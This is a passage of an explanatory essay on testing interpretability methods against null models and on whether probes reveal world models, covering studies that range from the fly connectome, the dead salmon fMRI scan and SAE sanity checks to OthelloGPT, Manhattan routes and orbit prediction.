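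They used the model to predict which neurons make a hungry fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. They activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and checked whether the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. Then they used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

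The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. The 10 hits out of 11 are better evidence, because only 14 of the 106 types extended the proboscis, so 11 types picked at random would probably have included only one or two of them. Ten out of 11 is 91%, which might be where Andregg's figure came from, but this experiment did not measure the behaviour of a virtual fly.

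The team also tested which neurons a fly needs to respond to water. Silencing five of the six types that the model had marked as necessary made flies extend the proboscis less often. Silencing four of the five types that it had marked as unnecessary made no significant difference.

Shiu and colleagues also ran a wiring control. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the proboscis motor neuron fired in every simulation with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with randomly shuffled connection strengths. Their model had no decoder that could learn to compensate for the shuffled wiring, as one might have in the sphinx. The shuffled networks might have done somewhat better if the team had chosen a new value of the free parameter for each.

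Some of the predictions went against what biologists would have expected. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, though they cannot stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions held in living flies. The model also covered two groups of touch neurons in the antennae that connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 connections and the other through 78. Recordings from flies confirmed its prediction that only the first group strongly activates the grooming neuron, although someone reading the map might expect both to activate it. When the researchers silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group could activate the grooming neuron too, but they had not yet tested this in flies.

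Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so the model misses cases where one neuron works by switching off another that is normally active. This may be why it was wrong about a neuron type called Phantom. It was also wrong about Usnea, a type that seems to depend on chemical signals that do not appear in the connectome. The model is adequate for predicting parts of the feeding and grooming circuits, but less so where this kind of inhibition or chemical signalling matters. These tests don't support using it to explain walking, which is a large part of what Eon's fly does.

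Models with many trained settings can also pass this kind of test. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built the visual model that Eon used, which covers 64 types of neuron. They took its wiring from the connectome and trained its unknown settings (734 by Shiu and colleagues' count) to detect motion. They did not train it to match recordings of neurons, yet The Transmitter reports that it accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different visual stimuli. Because each type of neuron in the model corresponds to a real one, researchers can check the predictions type by type. However, most published connectome models have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

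### Giving credit to the right part

Newer connectomes reduce the need for a trained link between brain and body. In 2026, Janelia released one for a male fly that includes the nerve cord, and people soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines how some of these work. The Beat Saber fly, which slashes at blocks in time to music, had trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of its visual input. Other projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome, which in Mineault's view makes the connectome "beside the point".

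The connectome in such a system should be credited only with what it adds beyond a replacement network given the same training. On Jin and colleagues' straight path, the error was 2.9 degrees lower with the real wiring than with the rewired version, and rewired connections and training were enough for the rest of the performance. Researchers who use probes to read information out of a language model need a similar comparison, because a probe is also trained.

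## Do interpretability methods tell a real mechanism from none?

The Tsinghua researchers tested the fly's wiring by replacing it with random wiring. Researchers can test an interpretability method similarly, by using it on a system they know lacks the mechanism they are looking for. If they seem to find the mechanism anyway, finding it in another system with the same method is weak evidence that it exists there. They can also try the method on a system they understand completely and see how much of its mechanism they recover.

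### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional MRI divides the brain into thousands of small blocks, or voxels, and tracks a signal related to blood flow in each one. Researchers look for voxels whose signal changes while a volunteer performs a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

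They tested 8,064 voxels and counted one as active if noise would produce such a large signal change less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. But with that many tests, noise alone should produce about

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

false alarms. They also tend to appear in clusters, because the analysis blurs neighbouring voxels together. A human scan with 130,000 voxels would produce about 130. When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained.

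In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made such a correction. *Go Figure* says the study's message was only that researchers should correct for multiple tests, and that people misinterpret it when they cite the salmon as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, which they often do.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

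A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind gives each pixel a value that shows how sensitive the network's answer is to it:

saliency = change in the network's score / small change in the pixel

Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Its maps often outline the object in the picture, which makes them look convincing.

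Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should when a network loses what it has learned. Maps from guided backpropagation did not change, even after all the weights had been replaced. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

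The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape could not have helped a network predict the label of a new image.

Two other methods showed why judging maps by eye is risky. Both multiply the saliency values by the image itself, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized. By then, the correlation between the new and original values, with signs included, had fallen to about zero.

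Guided backpropagation passed in a later study. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects and trained each network to identify only one of them, and guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the relevant object. The original test was probably harder to pass because, in a picture with a single object, a map of what matters and a map of the edges may look much the same. The 2021 paper still accepts that a useful map must depend on the network. Researchers have since applied the check to networks that locate objects, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), and to a newer kind of image classifier, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

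### A language model with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activity that varied with whether the review was positive or negative. They found some, and a probe also predicted the sentiment from the activations better than chance.

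They expect the usual correction for multiple tests to remove the individual correlations, as it did for the salmon. A probe's success can be harder to dismiss, because it need not come from noise. A random network turns the same word into the same starting numbers every time, so a probe can learn from labelled examples that the numbers for "awful" usually go with bad reviews. Only the probe has learned anything about sentiment, just as the decoder did all the learning in the digital sphinx.

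The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random copies, using the same method on each. The probability of doing this well without training is then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

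The researchers ran this test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, they were significantly better only at the middle layers. Beating random guessing is therefore far too easy a test. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random copies grew in the later layers and a larger test might have confirmed it.

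### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes look for something that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of features, which researchers then try to interpret. It approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Each d is a direction that stands for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current input. Most strengths are zero, and b is a constant offset. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the strengths from x, and its decoder stores the directions and adds them up.

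In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

loss = (squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Suppose one way of rebuilding a vector uses two features with strengths 2 and 1 and leaves an error of 0.4, while another uses ten features with a strength of 0.5 each and leaves an error of 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.6, so the ten features win. If λ is 0.2, they are 1.0 and 1.1, so the two features win. Some newer designs drop this penalty and simply limit how many features can be active.

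The loss doesn't measure meaning, or how the network uses its activations next. Researchers hope the features will be meaningful anyway, because they think networks store many more concepts than they have dimensions, each as its own direction, with only a few active at a time. If that is right, the network's own directions should describe its activations especially compactly.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually ask a language model to read passages in which a feature is active and describe what they have in common. They then test whether a language model can use that description to predict where the feature will be active. A high score means the description fits the feature well but does not show that the network uses the feature.

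### Features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each with several altered versions. One was the model before training. Two others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights, but one of these kept the trained word vectors at the input and output. As a control, they kept all the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the model could not recognise words.

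They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then judged whether marked words in new passages fitted the description. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also often similar for trained and random versions.

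A large random network is therefore almost as likely as a trained one to get a high average score, so a high score is very weak evidence that the features come from learning.

The features did differ in how widely their activity was spread across tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In the random versions, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

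Entropy was high throughout in the control, whose features responded to arbitrary words, so high entropy alone can't identify abstract features. It is informative only together with a good explanation score. Even so, entropy separated trained from random models when the standard scores did not.

Trained models have also done clearly better in some earlier comparisons. Heap and colleagues cite one on single-layer transformers and another on models trained on chess games. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data. Many concepts in language are rare, and the words for them are already sparse features.

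### Do random networks compute something real?

One reply is that the autoencoders made no mistake, because random networks do have interpretable features. Suppose the input to a layer is a mixture of a few features, x = Dz, where z holds their strengths and D their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are the same, and only the directions have changed, from D to WD. If one of the features was the word "cat", an autoencoder trained on the new activations may well find it again, and it would then be describing the random network accurately.

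But some of the structure may come from the network. Heap and colleagues also fed random noise with no sparse features into a small, random two-layer network. The output was nearly as easy to describe with a few features as the output for sparse input. They don't know how much each effect contributes in the random language models.

The reply is right about the weaker claims on the ladder, since a random network does contain information about words that can be read out, but it doesn't help with the stronger claims. A random network predicts text very badly, so a "cat" feature inside it cannot be part of a working method for predicting text. Finding a similar feature in a trained network is therefore little evidence that the feature is part of such a method there.

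### Autoencoders that learn very little

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders more directly. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at once.

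When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding only 3 of the 3,200 features, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

In a more realistic test, some features appeared in about one sample in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9%, mostly those that appeared most often. An autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features because the most common 8% of features in this test account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to learn it. This matters for safety research if dangerous behaviour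 depends on features that are rarely active.

The researchers also tested autoencoders on real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that kept part of their random starting values. The first had random directions that training could not change. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points.

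Descriptions of the soft-frozen features scored 0.88 on a test where guessing scores 0.5, while descriptions of the fully trained features scored 0.90. The scores below are for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion weights. "Finding a concept" measures how accurately a probe can recognise a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Causal editing |
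|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the causal editing test, researchers try to change one fact without disturbing others. For example, they might copy feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. They train a filter to choose which features to copy. With more than 70,000 features available, the filter may find a combination that works even if no single feature means much.

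Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning.

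The version with completely random directions is a purer null model, and it did much worse on causal editing. Across three model layers and several versions, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and 21 of 30 on finding a concept, so training improves the features somewhat. But a score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing that random directions score 0.56. On a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

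### A chip that engineers fully understand

The salmon and the random networks show whether a method produces false alarms. To find out what it misses, researchers need a system whose mechanism they already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

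Engineers can explain the chip as a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for instance, by adding two numbers), and stores the result. Small memory units called registers hold the numbers in use, and one of them, the accumulator, holds the results of arithmetic. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead a scientist to this explanation.

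| Method | What the researchers found | What they missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several types, including some that store values | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing transistors one at a time | Some that only one game needs | These do simple jobs such as addition and have no special link to a game |
| Relating activity to screen brightness | A few with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | The examples they examined do not directly control brightness |
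| Correlating activity | Weak links between pairs but strong ones across large groups, as in brains | How the transistors work together |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms similar to brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | The registers influence the accumulator, which is true | In Pitfall, no sign that the accumulator also influences the registers |
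| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | What the chip does with these signals |

Most of these findings are true, unlike the activity reported in the salmon's brain, but together they don't reveal the cycle. A method can therefore avoid false positives and still fail to explain the mechanism.

Removing transistors is the closest of these methods to an intervention in a neural network. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect, and removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that it contains transistors specialized for Donkey Kong, when those transistors may only carry out an operation that Donkey Kong uses to start and the other games don't.

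The experiments were partly to blame. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, which involves many operations at once. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. They also did not swap in values from another run, as interpretability researchers often do with networks. A method that fails on a chip might still work on a brain, but Jonas and Kording reply that the chip should be the easier case, since it is smaller, has no randomness and allows any experiment.

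### Networks with a known answer

A transformer with a known mechanism is a closer test of interpretability methods than a games chip, and researchers can now make one in two ways. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, directly into a transformer's weights. InterpBench is a set of transformers trained so that chosen components carry out a known circuit. If a method picks out other components, researchers know it is wrong. Compiled networks are much tidier than ordinary ones, so a method's failure on them is more informative than its success. Training a network to follow a circuit gives more natural weights, but a person still chose the mechanism.

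Korznikov and colleagues also tested the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark for sparse autoencoders that uses artificial activations instead of whole networks. Unlike their first artificial data, it includes features that tend to occur together, as real concepts do. With 100 features active at a time, TopK had an average similarity to the true features of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. The other three scored between 0.38 and 0.50, although all four designs explained at least 84% of the variance.

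TopK did not repeat its success on artificial data when tested on a real model. On Gemma 2, partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the fully trained one, as they did for the other designs. Artificial data can show that a design fails even under favourable conditions, but success on it may depend on a property that real activations lack, such as a fixed number of active features.

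### Which comparison answers which question

A random network is only one possible null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several others and notes that each answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | Is any relevant information present? |
| The same network with all its weights random | Does the finding depend on training? |
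| Trained word vectors with random later layers | Do the later layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block of layers reset to random weights | Does the finding depend on that block? |
| The same network earlier in its training | When did the finding appear? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method fit arbitrary answers just as well? |
| An autoencoder with random directions | Do the directions it learned matter? |

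The choice can change the conclusion, as one of the paper's experiments shows. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small Pythia model. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in location that a probe accounts for. Guessing gives an R² of about zero. The trained word vectors gave about 0.45 before any layer had processed them, and still gave about 0.38 after passing through random layers.

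Even the random layers seem to contain a map of the world when compared with guessing. Most of the information about location was already in the word vectors, which training had shaped, and the random layers only blurred it. The trained layers preserved and slightly improved it, and by the end of the network their advantage over the random layers was statistically clear. So the later layers seem to have learned something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

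None of these comparisons can rule out every shortcut, such as recognising a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. A feature that responds to descriptions of fraud might respond to any text about money and courts. To find out, researchers need to run passages about honest payments and ordinary lawsuits through the trained network.

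## If information can be read out of a network, does the network have a model of the world?

Some of the best-known claims about AI models rest on probes, which researchers have used to recover a game board, a map of the world and the force of gravity from networks trained only on lists of moves, text or positions. They often call what they find a world model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) defines a language model as containing a world model if researchers can recover a relevant property of that world from its activations and those activations also help cause its predictions. A probe can support only the first condition, and only if the probe didn't learn to compute the property itself.

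### How much of the answer comes from the probe

To train a probe, researchers run a network on labelled examples and save the activations. The network itself doesn't change. In a linear probe, each possible label gets a score

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where each h is one number from the activations. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the correct label usually scores highest, and researchers then count how many new examples the probe labels correctly. A more flexible probe replaces the sum with a small neural network. It can find information stored in a more complicated form, but it can also learn more of the task by itself.

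Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, researchers draw a random label for each word in the vocabulary and keep it, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as a preposition. Grammar is no help here. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure is then

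selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested how well probes could identify a word's part of speech, from 45 options, using the activity of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the flexible probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

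Other researchers objected to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single label in the control task, which makes the task unlike language and rather trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control task, which suggested it was unselective, although the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. They concluded that activations may help with random labels too. If so, the control score doesn't measure only what the probe can learn by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) recommends measuring how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the activations, because memorised labels need long descriptions.

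Researchers still use control tasks, now fitted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's written reasoning, would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat this control, which makes position alone an unlikely explanation.

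### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Anyone working out the legal moves from a list of past moves has to keep track of all these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. It was not given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network after removing every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which was about a quarter of all games.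 Its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than they did on a network with random weights. Flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but about 25% on the random one. If the flexible probes had computed the board from the moves themselves, they should have done well on both networks.

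To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's reading for one square switched to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information, because it can't have memorised which moves follow a position that never occurs.

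The failure of the linear probes turned out to depend on the question. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked linear probes whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. We can see why by writing +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 or −1 for whether black or white is to move. Then

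colour = owner × player to move

where +1 means black. A black disc on white's turn is (−1) × (−1) = +1. A linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them, so it can read the owner easily and the colour hardly at all. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, since the network may store it in terms that nobody has tried.

### One board or many local rules?

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. We would expect the opposite order if the network first worked out the board and then the legal moves. Late in a game, most squares are full and most empty squares are legal, so a cruder method may be enough. But editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use more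 than one method at once.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, looked at how the network works out the board. One rule it seems to follow is roughly "if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are not empty, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. The researchers also found many neurons that respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers identified about 75% of the 1,036 relevant patterns almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the network has a large collection of such rules and no compact method, though they couldn't rule one out.

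Some readers of the report replied that a collection of local rules might be an algorithm. A compiled program for checking legal moves also consists of many local checks, which would look like a jumble if a computer ran them all at once. This network mostly has to work in parallel, because following a game move by move can take 60 steps in sequence and it has only eight layers. The dispute is about how the network works out the board. Many imperfect rules can produce a good board, and Li and colleagues' edits had already shown that the resulting board affects the network's moves.

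*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as updating a board and then using it to predict moves, and it looks for the rules that individual neurons follow. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of Othello-like games in which researchers can change the rules for legal moves and for flipping discs separately, which should make it easier to tell what a network has learned about each.

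### Maps of space and time

In Othello, a probe's output can be compared with an exact board, but language models learn from text about a much messier world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from a language model's activations. The predicted coordinates look like a map of the world when plotted.

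Such a map is easier to produce than it looks. In an invented example, a network records only which country each city is in, and the probe learns the average latitude of each country. If latitudes vary by 30 degrees worldwide (one standard deviation) but by only 6 degrees within a country, the probe's R² is

1 − 6²/30² = 0.96

The plot would look much like a map, even though the network would have no information about whether Lyon is north or south of Paris. A harder test is to leave every French city out of the probe's training and then have the probe predict their positions, because it can't have learned an average for France.

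The way names occur together in text also carries geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. In the small Pythia model described earlier, the word vectors already contained most of the readable information about location. The maps are therefore much better evidence that location is present and readable than that a model consults a map when it answers a question. Papers such as *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accept that transformers can learn coordinates, but describe the models as often reactive rather than truly predictive.

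### Good directions from an impossible map

Another approach ignores the activations and checks whether a network's behaviour is consistent with a single world. The usual behavioural test is whether each predicted step is legal, but this is too easy to pass. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

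They proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a network allows the same onward directions after two routes that lead to the same street corner. The second takes two routes that lead to different corners and checks whether the network allows the directions possible from only one corner after the route to that corner, and not after the other route. Both tests use sequences of turns, because a single turn is sometimes not enough to tell two corners apart.

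To test these, Vafa and colleagues turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into directions such as "north, east, east" and trained transformers to continue them. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and one on random wandering. The last column below gives the share of journeys that stayed valid when the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with a random legal one.

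| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location found by probe | Same corner, same options | Different corners told apart | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could identify the network's location nine times out of ten. But the network did very badly when it was pushed off its route, so in this case the probe's success was a poor guide to whether the network could navigate.

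The researchers also drew the map implied by the third network's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check that occasional errors hadn't caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

The third network is harder to judge than the picture suggests, because it still completed 97% of journeys when half of its turns were random. Its score of 0.50 on the first test also comes from a strict rule. Two routes to the same corner leave the same options, so a comparison scores zero if the network treats even one sampled continuation differently. A network with a mostly correct map and scattered faults could therefore score badly. Such a network would still be a poor source for drawing a street map, which was one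 of the uses Vafa and colleagues had in mind.

They found a similar contrast in Othello. Li and colleagues' network trained on random games passed both tests, while the one trained on championship games failed both and also failed after detours. Random games and random routes include many situations that experts and taxi drivers avoid, which may be why networks learn more about the rules from them. GPT-4 solved every fully specified logic puzzle about seating arrangements but scored only 0.21 on the first test, though it and the other language models tested are now several generations old.

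### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network could also have a sound model without using it for anything new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how networks learn. If a network has learned Newton's mechanics, it should need only a few examples of a related quantity to work out the rest.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

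F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple comparison method, the same search found Newton's law every time.

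A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could infer the mass from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, so the network had only the distance to account for. It still didn't recover the law.

They also gave a small version of the task to three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows that they failed to recognise where it applied.

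Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. When the network could see 100 past positions, probes read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, the probes read the force better than the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian world model, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second a Newtonian one, after the physicist who explained them.

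The Newtonian result is less impressive than it sounds. For a planet of mass 1 and a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + force × (time step)²

The force is therefore approximately a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it has to predict. A linear probe can read the force from any network that does this task well and carries all three positions in its activations. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they haven't shown that the network would use the force to learn something new. But they showed that a small change in the set-up can determine which description fits best, and that the Keplerian network, which modeled the orbit as an ellipse, made more accurate predictions further ahead.

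Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello are more mixed than their summary suggests. The researchers trained the Othello transformer further on 100 games at a time, with random labels attached to boards. It was no better than an untrained transformer at giving the same answer for the same board (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart. It tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as if they were the same board. But when the new task was to identify which player had more discs, earlier training on moves raised accuracy from 75% to 96%, and it also helped on two other questions about the board. The network seems to have learned a good deal about the board that it could reuse, even if it didn't organise new learning around complete positions.

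### The same picture from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network's good performance can hide poor internal organisation. The paper studies small networks that each produce a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Researchers can therefore see a network's entire output at once, and can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture.

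Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved images with no fixed target, and the researchers trained the other by the standard method to produce the same image. The outputs matched, but the evolved network was built from reusable parts, while the trained one had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. Fractured means that separate pieces handle what should be a single concept, and entangled means that changing one thing disturbs unrelated things, as if altering a person's hair colour also altered the trees behind them. Varying a single weight changed the evolved network's image in far more meaningful ways than it changed the trained network's.

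The researchers suspect that large models have the same fault and that it limits them where training data is scarce. They present this as a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to treat it only as that. They call the comparison with language models a rough analogy and don't claim that standard training always produces such disorder. A network that draws one skull has only one picture to get right, so nothing in its training penalises a patchwork. A language model has to handle text it has never seen, and reusing one method in many places may help it do so. The evolved network also had an unusual history, growing gradually from smaller ones. As with the lobster circuits, very different internal structures produced the same output, but the experiment doesn't show which kind a large model has.

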